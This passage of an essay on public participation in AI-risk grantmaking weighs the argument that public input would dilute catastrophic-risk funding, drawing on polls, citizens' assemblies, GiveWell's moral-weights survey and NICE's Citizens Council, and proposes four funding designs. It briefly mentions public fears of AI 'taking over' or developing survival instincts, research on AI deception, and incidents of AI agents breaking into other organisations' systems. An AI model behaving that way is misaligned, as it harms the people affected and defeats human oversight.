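4. Shared decisions therefore move money to familiar causes, such as health, schools and jobs.

The size of the loss depends on how much power the participants have and how different their priorities are:

share of the budget lost = (share participants control) × (share of that money they would spend elsewhere)

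Suppose a funder spends $100 million a year on AI risk, and a public panel would put three-quarters of any money it controlled into other causes. If the panel controls a fifth of the budget, $15 million leaves the field, and if it controls the whole budget, $75 million does. If the panel can fund only work on catastrophic risks, the money stays in the field, although the panel may still pick projects that specialists consider useless.

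The argument also assumes that the funder spends more on AI risk than the public would. That is surely true of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended about 86% of its 2025 money for AI. But many foundations spend nothing on AI risk, and a public panel there could only move money towards it.

### The debate over *Democratising Risk*

Two researchers who study these risks made the best-known call for including more people in decisions about them, in *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021). At the time, Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. An existential risk is usually defined as one that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

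In "Democratising Risk" (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that a small group's values had shaped the study of existential risk. The field's most influential approach, which they called "techno-utopian", combined three beliefs. Transhumanism is the view that people should explore ways of life beyond present human limits. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should create as much wellbeing as possible, including by bringing more happy beings into existence. Strong longtermism is the view that, for some choices, the effects on the distant future matter most. Few people hold all three. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. The field's money also came largely from a few technology billionaires and millionaires, some of whom advised the institutes they paid for.

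The values determine what counts as a disaster. Under the field's original definition, a peaceful and fair society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone. Most people would probably find this strange, but Cremer and Kemp accepted that most would agree extinction is worth avoiding. Disagreement grows when researchers try to say which futures are worth protecting.

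They gave three reasons for involving more people. Humanity's survival is a shared project, so excluding people from it requires a strong argument. Diverse groups also make better judgments, and voters restrain dangerous measures that a small group might accept. They suggested surveys, assemblies and a more varied field. Policy recommendations for reducing these risks would go to deliberative assemblies, then to a wider pool of citizens for approval.

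Their proposals were mostly about research and policy, but readers soon applied them to grants. On effective altruism's main online forum, one critic asked whether Open Philanthropy should let a globally representative assembly allocate its money by majority vote. The critic expected funding for AI safety, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to fall, because the typical person in the world is strongly religious, probably nationalist, and unwilling to pay high carbon taxes. Another reader answered that these attitudes might have little to do with which catastrophe a person finds most serious, and that the prediction was based mainly on intuition.

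The critic also compared the field to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Its contributors are highly educated and far from typical too, and few people want to replace them with a citizens' assembly. Cremer replied that the paper had never proposed replacing experts. Many countries now run citizens' assemblies on climate, which leave the scientific assessment to the IPCC. She also denied that democratic funding meant giving the money to governments.

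Her answer fits climate policy well, because scientists estimate the warming and elected governments decide what to do about it. An AI risk funder's staff and donors estimate the danger, choose the response and pay for it, so there is no obvious stage at which the public would have a say. An assembly could help choose the response without claiming to know how AI models work.

A reader who defended much of the paper raised a harder objection. This reader thought that democratic methods might suit governance, but that using them to allocate grants would rule out both finding neglected causes and "hits-based giving", which means funding many projects that will probably fail for the sake of a few that may succeed hugely.

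The reader who had doubted the critic's prediction suggested that Open Philanthropy test it by commissioning a citizens' assembly to allocate its existential-risk budget. Open Philanthropy's own researchers would be the expert speakers, and the assembly's allocation would be compared with what staff would have chosen. If staff could not convince a randomly chosen group, the problem might be the people, the explanation or the idea itself. The critic thought the experiment would use money that could do more good elsewhere, and that fixing the assembly's aim in advance would be undemocratic. The reader replied that somebody has to set the question for any assembly.

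Cost is a weak objection to the test, since members could divide the budget on paper while staff continued to make grants. But if Open Philanthropy's researchers gave all the briefings, outsiders would learn little from the assembly agreeing with them, because members might just have believed the only people they heard from. Disagreement after those briefings would be more informative.

### What the public worries about

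People may worry a great deal about a problem that receives little money, for example because they expect governments or companies to deal with it. The first step of the dilution argument depends on the assumption that a neglected cause is an unpopular one.

Recent polls suggest that this now describes AI. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports on a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First, published in June 2026. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between major powers. Respondents' most common fears included job losses, misuse by criminals or other bad actors, and loss of human control over advanced AI. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

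The survey covered Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam as well as rich countries, so the concern extends beyond the places that fund AI safety work. It predates the incidents that companies disclosed from July onwards, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems. Concern has probably risen since then, but it could fade as news coverage declines.

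Spending on AI risk has not kept pace with public concern about it. GZERO Media reports a projection of more than $2 trillion in global AI spending in 2026. The $1.85 billion that Manifund's listed funders expect to spend on AI risk is less than a thousandth of that. By this measure catastrophic AI risk is still neglected, but it is hard to argue that the public is unaware of it or indifferent to it.

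A poll answer is a poor guide to how someone would spend a budget. Respondents could name several top concerns without having to choose among them, and "AI development" covers jobs, schools and fake videos as well as catastrophic risks. A person who fears losing an office job might want the money to go to retraining and see no use for research into whether AI models deceive their users.

Survey answers also depend on how the questions are worded. Policy Magazine's *The World is Worried About AI* describes an Ipsos survey in which 51% had confidence in "narrow" AI, such as translation tools and spam filters. Confidence fell when the questions mentioned "artificial general intelligence" or "super intelligence", which make people think of machines beyond human control. A funder could therefore get more or less fearful answers by choosing its terms.

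People can enjoy using a chatbot and still fear what more advanced AI might do. In many of the 30 countries Ipsos surveyed, the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. These people may be less willing to support grants to groups that campaign to slow AI down.

Leaders and experts do not always rank the risk higher than the public does. More than 1,300 of them assessed 33 global risks for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), and they ranked "adverse outcomes of AI" 30th over the next two years. In their ten-year ranking, it rose more places than any other risk. A funder worried about dilution therefore has reason to worry about a panel of eminent people too, particularly if it asks them about the near future. The comparison with the Public First survey is rough, because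 the two asked different questions over different periods.

### How people rank AI risks against each other

A public panel could also move money from catastrophic AI risks to everyday ones. The best evidence on this is *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), by the Collective Intelligence Project, an American organisation that develops ways for the public to influence technology. OpenAI agreed beforehand to consider the results and respond to them.

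Over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 Americans, representative by age, gender, income and region, completed a sentence about what mattered to them in making AI safe for the public. They saw two possible endings at a time, chose the one they preferred, and could add their own. The organisers wrote 92 endings, and participants added 44 that passed moderation. Software then ranked all 136 by how often each won.

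The top five all came from participants. The winner, with a score of 67, asked that people fully understand AI systems and warned against relying too heavily on something they don't understand. Next came sufficient regulation, with 66. The least popular statement, with 20, wanted to get rid of regulations and let AI "run wild". The organisers grouped the statements into 15 categories and ranked them by average score. The nine highest were:

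| Rank | Category | What the statements were about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oversight | Human control and monitoring of AI systems |
| 2 | Understanding | Whether people know how the systems work |
| 3 | Governance | Regulation, company accountability and risk management |
| 4 | Misuse | Scams, hacking, weapons, disinformation and violence |
| 5 | Performance and truthfulness | Accuracy and reliability |
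| 6 | Advanced AI | AI "taking over" or developing survival instincts |
| 7 | Ecosystem | Monopolies and arms races between developers |
| 8 | Diversity and inclusion | Unequal treatment of different groups |
| 9 | Social and economic effects | Jobs, inequality, democracy and the environment |

The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. Of the 15 categories in the table, 11 were kinds of risk. Misuse, which included biological weapons along with scams and hate speech, ranked highest among these, and AI takeover ranked third, ahead of jobs, bias, privacy and mental health. If a panel of these people had divided an AI safety budget by their rankings, it would probably have funded a good deal of work that AI risk funders already support, such as policy work and independent monitoring.

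The participants did not divide a budget, and the question limited them to AI, so the exercise cannot show whether they would have moved money from malaria nets to AI oversight. The average scores also depend on how the organisers worded and sorted their own statements. For example, the most popular statement combined understanding with over-reliance, and the organisers made over-reliance one of their main findings. Yet the category for AI's effects on people's thinking skills ranked only twelfth.

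Under their moderation rules, the organisers removed statements that they could not act on. One of their examples was that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL", so anyone who wanted to stop AI development could not find out how many others agreed. The statement that AI models are dangerous and "should be regulated like nuclear weapons" stayed in but came third from bottom with 35. In 2023, at least, these Americans wanted regulation but did not favour the comparison with nuclear weapons.

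Six participants later joined an online discussion with OpenAI. The organisers chose them from available volunteers, so they were probably more interested in the subject than the other participants. One feared that AI would become better than people at every decision, that governments would come to depend on it, and that people would lose control of their lives. Some AI risk researchers share this worry, but the participant came to it from everyday experience, without any theory about machines seeking power.

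The Collective Intelligence Project has since started a regular international survey, the Global Dialogues. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. The online tool collects people's reasons as well as their answers. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* covers a round about AI agents, which act on a person's behalf. Nearly half the respondents said that AI should face stricter rules than ordinary apps, and most thought that the companies building the systems were mainly responsible for the systems' actions. The organisers call these rounds deliberation, but respondents get much less time and information than members of an assembly, so their answers should be treated as survey results.

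Expert opinion is closer to the American ranking than the dilution argument implies. Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describes a Delphi study in which 272 international AI experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They answered in several rounds and could reconsider after seeing the group's earlier answers. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the five risks they expected to cause the most severe harm over five years were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, and false information.

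The public also put misuse near the top, naming both weapons and false information. It gave less weight to competition and monopolies, which came seventh. Some of the differences may reflect timing, since the experts answered more than two years later, after AI systems had improved a great deal. Both groups compared AI risks only with one another, not with disease or poverty.

### What people said after deliberation

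The third step in the dilution argument is that discussion changes too little. Two assemblies give some idea of what people conclude after discussing AI, although neither allocated any money.

Belgium's government convened a citizens' panel on AI during its 2024 presidency of the Council of the European Union. AGE Platform Europe's *AGE joined citizen debate on artificial intelligence at the BEEU final event* (2024) describes 60 randomly selected Belgians who met over three weekends between February and April. They wrote nine key messages for politicians and companies. The first, according to Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024), was that AI should help people at work without replacing them. Press Club Brussels' *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* adds that the panel's concerns were still some way from what the AI Act, the EU's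 main AI law, covers.

In 2025, researchers at the Swiss university EPFL and the University of Geneva held an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland with the association Demoscan. Members met for four full days and made proposals to the political authorities. EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* reports that people used AI heavily but were seriously concerned about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy.

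These are mostly present-day harms, and OpenAI's Nonprofit Commission also leaned toward them, putting safety research seventh among its funding priorities. If a funder let similar groups divide a general AI budget, they would probably give more of it to jobs, privacy and faked images than AI risk funders do now. This is the best support for the dilution argument, though it suggests that money would shift within AI spending more than it would move to unrelated causes.

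This evidence is still weak support, because no one gave either group a budget and asked how much should go to catastrophic risks. Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the firm that ran the Belgian sessions, says that members wrote a vision of what they did and did not want from AI instead of a list of recommendations. A vision does not have to rank anything, and people asked how AI should fit into their lives will naturally talk about everyday concerns.

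A group's task can outweigh the priorities its members bring. Members of Engelhorn's council in Austria were asked to reduce inequality, and they funded shelters, conservation and tax campaigns, whatever causes they might have chosen for themselves. People can usually distinguish spending their own money from helping to carry out someone else's stated purpose. A panel would probably accept that its budget exists to prevent mass deaths, as long as the organisers said so before people agreed to serve.

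Opinions can also change a lot in a few weekends, as they did in Austria on wealth taxes. Cremer and Kemp argue that citizens tend to become more concerned about global threats when they study them. They point out that climate assemblies have recommended sweeping changes, including laws against ecocide, the mass destruction of nature. But climate change is an easier subject for an assembly than AI risk, because its effects are already visible and scientists agree on the main facts.

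Whether public input moved money toward or away from AI safety would depend heavily on how members were briefed. One organiser could truthfully tell them that experts in the Delphi study gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Another could truthfully tell them that leaders surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked AI 30th of 33 risks over two years. Members who heard only the first would probably vote for more AI safety work, and those who heard only the second would probably vote for less. A confident prediction that public input would dilute this funding therefore depends on an assumption about who will brief the members.

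### Votes and long shots

Participants may reject the unusual projects that AI risk funders want to back, whatever their views on AI risk in general. Someone might fund these projects because long shots can produce more benefit on average than safe projects. Suppose ten long shots cost $1 million each, and each has a 10% chance of producing $20 million worth of benefit. Together they produce $20 million on average. Ten safe projects at the same price, each certain to produce $1.5 million worth, produce $15 million.

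The long shots are the better choice on average, but there is a 35% chance that all ten fail. A panel that has to explain ten failures to its neighbours might well prefer the safe projects. A majority vote makes this more likely, because projects that most people already find promising are rarely long shots.

The objection holds for majority votes on single projects, and also for professional committees whose members must all agree before money goes out. Rules that guarantee a minority its own share of the budget, such as equal shares, let a few enthusiasts back a project that everyone else doubts. Panels can therefore fund long shots in principle, although a few enthusiasts can only afford projects of a limited size.

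Speed is a bigger practical obstacle. Some opportunities last only weeks, such as funding advice to legislators while they draft a law. An assembly that needs six weekends would finish too late for most of them. But a funder can let its staff decide these grants and still give the public a say in decisions that can wait.

The claim that voters cannot identify neglected causes is a serious one. The critic of *Democratising Risk* pointed out that Open Philanthropy had been the main funder of work on pandemic risks for several years, and argued that the world would have been much better prepared for Covid if its priorities had been followed. A public vote in 2018 would probably have ranked pandemics well below cancer or schools. People cared a great deal about pandemics by 2020, but it was then too late to prepare.

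One correct early bet suggests that small groups are better than large ones at spotting a problem early, but it does not show that funders usually bet correctly, since a cause that nobody else supports may also be a mistake. AI risk funders identified their cause roughly a decade ago, and many people now recognise the danger. A vote today would be about how to spend money on it, so the case for keeping outsiders away is weaker than it was at the beginning.

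### Blind spots that similar funders may share

Keeping decisions within a small group is also risky, because people with the same education, friends and sources of income tend to make the same mistakes, and adding more of them does not help much. Suppose each reviewer misses a serious flaw 30% of the time. Three reviewers would all miss it only 2.7% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but 30% of the time if they always made the same mistakes, in which case the second and third reviewers would add nothing.

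AI risk funders are not that uniform, as the very different grants chosen by the Survival and Flourishing Fund's tracks show. But they have more in common than a random group would. Many know one another, several depend on Moskovitz's money, and they read the same forums.

Cremer and Kemp based part of their case on models by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group can solve problems more accurately than a less diverse one, even when its members are less able. The critic, who had written a doctoral thesis on democratic theory, replied that such results depend on assumptions, especially that voters are not systematically biased.

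The reply is correct. If 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, the majority is right only about 16% of the time. Most people might do worse than a coin toss when judging whether a particular experiment can detect deception by an AI model, and a vote would then be even less accurate. They are less likely to be systematically wrong about whether they would accept constant surveillance in return for safety, because much of that question is about their own values.

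Surveillance is also the best example of a problem that outsiders might catch. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the founders of the field, has argued that some future technologies could be so easy to misuse that the world might need to monitor everyone constantly to survive them. He imagined people wearing devices with cameras and microphones. Cremer and Kemp object that such a system could itself produce a permanent dictatorship, and that governments often abuse emergency powers. Bostrom's proposal was conditional, but a funder could easily pay for work on monitoring technology without asking how people would feel about living under it, which a panel of ordinary residents would ask at once.

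Cremer and Kemp's other example is that leading writers on existential risk blamed new technology for most of the danger but rarely asked how to halt its development. In *The Precipice*, a widely read book on existential risk, Toby Ord gave AI the largest share of the risk this century. He recommended research on making advanced AI safe, but not moratoria or surveys of citizens. People who thought advanced AI was essential to a good future would tend to overlook the option of stopping its development. A group without that belief might consider it, although the low ranking of the nuclear weapons comparison in 2023 suggests that the public would not necessarily favour strict limits.

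Financial incentives can produce blind spots as well. A commenter who hoped to get a grant for work on beneficial AI admitted having an incentive to think such work is important. Most people a funder would normally consult have the same incentive, since they work for its grantees or would like to. Randomly chosen residents usually have nothing to gain. They may not know enough to notice a technical mistake, but they can ask why everyone advising the funder earns a living by working on the problem.

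*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), a later version of the paper, makes the stronger accusation that the dominant approach suits elites who themselves contribute to existential risk. The critic had asked how spending on pandemics, AI alignment and nuclear war could entrench anyone's power, which is still a fair question. A defender replied that the money goes mostly to wealthy Western organisations when it might have gone to the world's poor. But a grant's main effect comes from the work it pays for, and work that prevented a pandemic could benefit poor countries more than anyone.

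The public also has blind spots. The critic noted that majorities accepted slavery and the subjection of women, so a funder should not assume that an unpopular view is wrong. Cremer and Kemp treat people's caution about nuclear power and genetically modified crops as a sign that they take risk seriously, but it might equally show that they fear some risks far more than the evidence warrants. A defender of the paper settled on a more modest claim, that a small and unusual group should study how similar groups went wrong in the past.

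One close precedent dates from around 2000, when some people feared that a new particle collider might destroy the Earth and physicists wrote reports to reassure them. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* examines what chance of catastrophe those reports treated as acceptable. The managers of such facilities chose which scientists to consult, and those scientists applied their personal standards, which might not have matched the views of either the public or specialists in risk analysis. Consulting more physicists would not have solved this. Risk analysts could have found the errors in the reports' reasoning, and members of the public could have said how much risk they would accept for the sake of an experiment.

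## Designs that combine public input with a catastrophic-risk remit

The collider physicists both estimated the chance of a disaster and decided how small a chance was acceptable. An AI risk funder could separate these two tasks by asking the public what matters and leaving staff to estimate which grants would help. It could also let a citizens' assembly choose the funder's methods, hand a small part of its budget to a panel, or let outsiders inspect its decisions afterwards. All four designs can keep the money going to catastrophic AI risk work, but they give outsiders very different amounts of power. The costs below are for a funder that spends $400 million a year, roughly what Coefficient Giving spent on AI in 2025.

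### Values from the public, estimates from staff

Staff would start by listing the value judgments behind their grants. For example, they might assume that a future in which people live comfortably under AI systems they can't control is as bad as extinction. A random sample of people, or a panel with a few days to think, would say how bad each outcome is compared with the others. Staff would then estimate how much each grant lowers the chance of each outcome, and combine the two:

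value of a grant = sum over all outcomes of (how bad the public thinks the outcome is) × (how much staff think the grant lowers its chance)

Suppose grant A lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, and grant B lowers the chance of a loss of control that leaves people comfortable by five in a million. If the two outcomes are equally bad, B is worth five times as much as A. If the public thinks the loss of control is only a tenth as bad as extinction, A is worth twice as much as B. The public's view of how bad each outcome is changes which grant is worth more, and nobody outside the funder has to judge a technical claim.

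### GiveWell's survey in Kenya and Ghana

GiveWell has tried using public input in its work on health and poverty. To compare a charity that prevents malaria deaths with one that gives cash to poor families, it must decide how much extra income is worth as much as a life. It calls these numbers "moral weights" and used to set them by taking the median of its staff's answers. In 2019 it paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey people similar to those its charities serve. According to GiveWell's *IDinsight — Beneficiary Preferences Survey (2019)*, the grant was $474,374, more than three-quarters of it for IDinsight's staff.

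IDinsight interviewed about 1,820 people in Kenya and Ghana, whose consumption averaged $329, according to *Lessons from applying value of statistical life and alternate methods*. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes two main kinds of question. In one, interviewers described a disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years and a vaccine that would cut this to 15. They then asked what people would pay for the vaccine. People would pay an average of about $204 to vaccinate a child under five. It takes 200 vaccines to prevent one death, so this values a young child's life at about $41,000.

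In the other, people chose between programmes for their community. One programme might save six children and give $1,000 each to five families, while another might save five children and give $1,000 each to ten families. IDinsight converted the answers into weights, which appear in the table beside GiveWell's own. A weight of 100 means preventing one death is worth as much as doubling one person's consumption for 100 years.

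| Source of the weights | Death of a child under five | Death of an older person |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Survey, willingness to pay | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, choices between programmes | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell, after the survey | 100 | 100 |
| GiveWell, 2020 (malaria deaths) | 117 | 83 |

For young children, GiveWell moved just over halfway to the survey's lower figure and a fifth of the way to the higher one. It said other arguments for valuing health more also influenced the change.

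GiveWell had good reasons not to go further. Only about 34% of respondents could say whether a 1 in 100 risk of death was larger than a 2 in 1,000 risk. In an early pilot, people offered only about twice as much for a vaccine that was 30 times as effective. In the choices between programmes, 38% always chose to save the children, even when the alternative gave families $10 million in cash. GiveWell (2020) accepted that this might be what people really believed, but said it did not help it allocate money.

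The following year GiveWell revised how it weighed deaths at different ages. It gave 60% of the weight to answers from about 70 of its largest donors, 10% to a staff member's earlier weights, and 30% to a standard measure of years of life lost, which partly served as a proxy for the survey. The donors' answers were quick to collect and covered newborns and stillbirths, which the survey left out. One online reader was surprised that donors counted for so much, since they neither receive the aid nor know much about the places where it goes. The survey kept more influence over how GiveWell weighed lives against income, because GiveWell left that ratio at its 2019 level.

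GiveWell said the new weights had no major impact on how it divided its money in 2019, but IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* says respondents' preferences pushed GiveWell to give more to health charities. Both could be true, because the higher weights lasted. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* gives the current weight for a young child as 116, based partly on the survey. The survey cost about a tenth of a percent of the $397 million GiveWell directed in 2024, and may have influenced several years of grants. Neither organisation says how much money the survey redirected.

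In 2025 GiveWell paid IDinsight another $299,083 to review the research and test better methods in Kenya and India. Interviewers gave people time to think and asked them to explain the question back, but IDinsight found this did not make their answers more consistent. Many people still put saving lives above large sums of money, often on moral principle.

An AI risk funder would have more trouble with probabilities than GiveWell did, because its probabilities are smaller and experts dispute them, so it would do better to ask people only to compare outcomes. It should also decide in advance how to treat answers that don't fit its formula. Some people will say that no medical benefit could justify any risk of extinction, just as many Kenyans and Ghanaians refused to trade children's lives for cash. If the funder discards such answers after seeing them, the public's input will be limited to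 values the funder can accept.

### NICE's Citizens Council

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments are worth paying for. In 2002 it set up a standing panel, the Citizens Council. NICE's chairman explained in a foreword to the Council's *Quality Adjusted Life Years (QALYs) and the severity of illness* (2008) that it did so because NICE and its advisers were well qualified to make scientific judgments but had "no special legitimacy" to impose their own values.

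The Council had 30 members who broadly matched the population. In its early years it met for three days twice a year and paid each member £150 a day, according to Gulland (2002), *NICE proposals for citizens council condemned by patients*. Members' pay therefore came to about £27,000 a year, plus the cost of staff, travel and speakers. The head of the Patients Association called the plan a token gesture. By 2016 the Council met for only two days a year, according to Haslam (2016), *The NICE Citizens Council and the role of social value judgements*. NICE's advisory committees usually supplied its questions, it had no say on individual treatments, and the board decided how to use its reports.

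In 2008 NICE asked the Council whether it should take the severity of a disease into account. NICE measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in perfect health or the equivalent, such as two years at half of perfect health. At the start, 20 of the 26 members present said yes, three said no and three didn't know. After hearing from experts, they voted 24 to 2 in favour. All 24 wanted committees to consider severity alongside the other evidence rather than build it into the QALY formula, which they feared would make decisions harder to understand.

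During the meeting, members filled in the questionnaire NICE uses to measure quality of life. One member, a cheerful wheelchair user, received a score below zero, a rating worse than death. A NICE adviser replied that the questionnaire was meant to describe whole populations. Members could see the problem without being economists, and the Council still asked for a thorough review of the questionnaire.

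NICE drew on the Council's views for *Social Value Judgements*, the guide to principles for its committees, but it could also reject them. Council members voted 21 to 6 that people in desperate and exceptional circumstances should sometimes receive more help than cost-effectiveness would justify. According to The Independent's *NHS should not save patients' lives if it costs too much*, NICE rejected this advice in 2008, explaining that spending without limit on one patient could deprive others of care.

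NICE eventually took severity into account, as the Council wanted, but it did so through fixed rules, which the Council had opposed. *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles* (Charlton, 2021) describes how NICE adopted them. From 2009, for example, a treatment that extended the lives of dying patients could cost about £50,000 per QALY, when the usual limit was £20,000 to £30,000. In 2022 NICE replaced this rule with a "severity modifier", which gives extra weight to health gains in severe disease. It has since commissioned a larger study of public preferences, which could inform the size of those weights, according to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026).

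*Public values and plurality in health priority setting* reports no evidence that the Council has met since 2015. In January 2020 NICE replaced *Social Value Judgements* with a shorter document, which Charlton found has more on procedure and less on the grounds for decisions. NICE now recruits a new group for each topic. It asked 28 people about health inequalities in 2021, 23 about the environment in 2022 and 56 about how NICE should choose its topics in 2023.

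NICE only consulted the Council's members, who could not make it keep its values, its document or the panel itself. An AI risk funder could go further by promising to use the public's weights until the next panel meets and to explain in writing any grant that departs from them.

This design poses little danger to work on catastrophic risks because staff keep control of the estimates and the grants, but that control also means they could cancel out the public's influence. If the public's weights halved the score of a grant that staff liked, staff could double their estimate of its effect. No trial could check the new estimate, so staff should record their estimates before they see the weights. A survey like GiveWell's would cost about 0.1% of a $400 million budget, and a standing panel could cost less.

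### An assembly with a fixed remit

In this design, the donor restricts the money to reducing catastrophic AI risk, and an assembly decides how to divide it among broad approaches. The organisers publish the question for comment, state it in their invitations and draw the members by lot. After hearing experts who disagree with one another, members set the shares for approaches such as research on controlling AI systems, independent testing, defences against engineered viruses and campaigns for stricter laws. Staff choose the grants within each share, so they can still approve an urgent one in days.

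Members would have far more power than those of NICE's Council if the funder promised in advance to follow their division of the budget. Whether the focus stays on catastrophic risk would depend mainly on how the donor words the remit. If "catastrophic" covers anything members find terrible, much of the budget could go to work on job losses or faked images. A stricter test would admit a project only if its success would make mass death, extinction or a permanent loss of human control less likely.

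Someone has to apply that test to doubtful cases, such as a project against AI-written propaganda whose applicants say it could stop a dictator from seizing power. If staff decide, they can veto any project they dislike by calling it irrelevant. A panel of three referees would be fairer, with one chosen by the funder, one by the assembly and one acceptable to both.

A remit can also be so narrow that members have little to decide, for example if it allows only technical research. A remit to secure a flourishing long-term future has a different problem, because it brings in the disputed ideas about progress that Cremer and Kemp criticised.

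The Guter Rat cost €3 million to run, which is a reasonable guide to what an assembly would cost. That is a little under 1% of a $400 million budget. If the assembly's decision lasted two years, the yearly cost would be half that.

If the donor sets the remit, public input is no check on the choice of cause. An assembly that may only discuss AI cannot consider whether the money should go to malaria instead.

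Many disputes about AI risk funders concern methods, such as whether to campaign for a halt to AI development, pay for surveillance technology or support groups on the political right. A citizens' assembly with binding votes would let outsiders overrule the donor on all of these. A catastrophic-risk remit is acceptable if it leaves members free to reach a decision the donor would dislike. Members have real power if a donor who opposes a halt must still pay for a campaign in favour of one when they vote for it, but little if they can only choose among things the donor already funds.

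Members should also be able to criticise the remit. Before 2008 some members of NICE's Council had doubts about the whole QALY system, and the Council had suggested discussing it formally. When NICE asked only about severity, members answered and then called for a review of the system. A funder could promise to publish such criticism, reply to it, and reconsider the remit every few years.

### A reserved share of the budget

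A funder could also let a panel of residents drawn by lot choose the grants for a small part of its budget. One percent of a $400 million portfolio is $4 million, as much as the Transformative AI Fund expects to give away in 2026. The funder would put the money in a separate account at the start of the year so that it couldn't take it back after an unwelcome decision. Advisers who receive no money from the funder would tell the panel whether each project could work. The funder could veto a grant only on grounds it had listed beforehand.

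The panel's share of the portfolio limits how much money it can divert from catastrophic-risk work. If the panel spent three-quarters of its $4 million on everyday harms from AI, catastrophic-risk work would lose $3 million, or 0.75% of the portfolio. If the panel controlled 10% of the portfolio and divided it the same way, the loss would be $30 million.

The same limit applies to accountability, because the donor and staff still control the other 99%. As with public seats in the S-process, staff could also offset the panel's choices when spending the rest of the budget, for example by skipping a laboratory that the panel has funded. The funder could avoid this by offering the panel only applications that staff have turned down. The panel's grants would then all be ones that staff would not have made, but it would be choosing from projects that specialists doubted. Some of these would still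 deserve money, especially if staff had lacked the time to assess them properly.

GiveWell considered a related idea in 2020. It was unsure how to value the lives of newborns, and said that if this uncertainty affected a grant, it might set aside some money for projects that looked good under "other reasonable moral weights". A funder that is unsure of its own values could use a small part of its budget in this way to test other people's.

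Running the panel would take up a larger share of a small budget than of a large one. If 20 members each worked 50 hours at $50 an hour, their pay would come to $50,000. Advisers and an organiser might cost another $200,000, bringing the total to about 6% of the $4 million. A full assembly that cost as much as the Guter Rat would use up most of the budget.

### A panel that reviews grants afterwards

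Outsiders can also hold a funder to account without choosing any grants. A panel drawn by lot could carry out the confidential check of grant files described earlier every year, in the following steps:

1. An outside body picks 12 people by lottery and selects about 40 of the past year's files.
2. Members spend a few days learning how the funder works, and get an independent technical adviser.
3. They answer the same questions about every file. Did the reasons match the funder's criteria? Did staff consider who might be harmed? Did they declare their ties to the applicant?
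4. The panel publishes its findings without identifying details.
5. The funder replies to each finding within 60 days, saying what it will change or why it won't.
6. The next year's panel checks whether the funder kept its promises.

People without technical training can answer these questions. In the hypothetical virus experiment, they could not say whether the test was well designed, but they could see whether anyone had thought about the neighbours. If members found the same fault in 6 of 40 randomly chosen files, the true rate across all files would probably be between about 7% and 29%. This would be enough to show that staff have a bad habit, but it would be hard to tell a year later whether the staff had improved.

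The panel would give the funder a strong duty to explain itself, because the funder would have to answer people who had read its reasons. NICE's board, by contrast, could decide how to use the Council's reports. Panel members would have no power over money, but the funder could agree that if it missed the deadline to reply, the share of its budget reserved for a public panel would rise by one percentage point. A funder with a budget of $400 million would then lose control of another $4 million if it ignored the report.

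The review would not divert any grants directly, though staff might start avoiding long shots that would look foolish in the files. The panel should therefore judge each grant on the reasoning behind it when it was made, and expect many projects to fail. Paying 12 members $50 an hour for 80 hours each would cost $48,000. An adviser, an organiser and staff time to prepare the files might bring the total to $250,000.

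| Design | Power given to outsiders | Danger to the catastrophic-risk focus | Likely cost for a $400m funder | Does it answer the complaint of unaccountability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public values, staff estimates | Influence over how staff rank grants | Low | About $500,000 for a survey | It only consults, unless the funder binds itself to the weights |
| Assembly with a fixed remit | Division of the budget among approaches | Low to moderate, depending on the wording | About €3 million | Yes for methods, if the result binds; no for the choice of cause |
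| Reserved 1% | Control of $4 million | At most $4 million a year | About $250,000 | Yes, for that 1% |
| Review panel | None over money | Very low | About $250,000 | Partly, because the funder must explain itself but faces no sanction unless one is added |

### A trial with 200 applications

An AI risk funder could compare a panel's choices with its staff's in an ordinary grant round:

1. Staff remove applications that are illegal or dangerous, or too large for the round, until 200 remain.
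2. Staff pick the 50 they would fund.
3. A panel drawn by lot, which has had a briefing from experts who disagree, picks its own 50 without seeing the staff's list.
4. The funder pays for every project on both lists.
5. It draws lots among the projects on only one list, funding half of the staff's and half of the panel's.
6. Two years later, reviewers who don't know who picked each project rate the results.

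With 40 members reading 25 applications each, every application would get five readers. If the panel picked at random, it would choose a quarter of all the applications and so, on average, a quarter of the staff's 50:

expected shared picks = 50 × 50 ÷ 200 = 12.5

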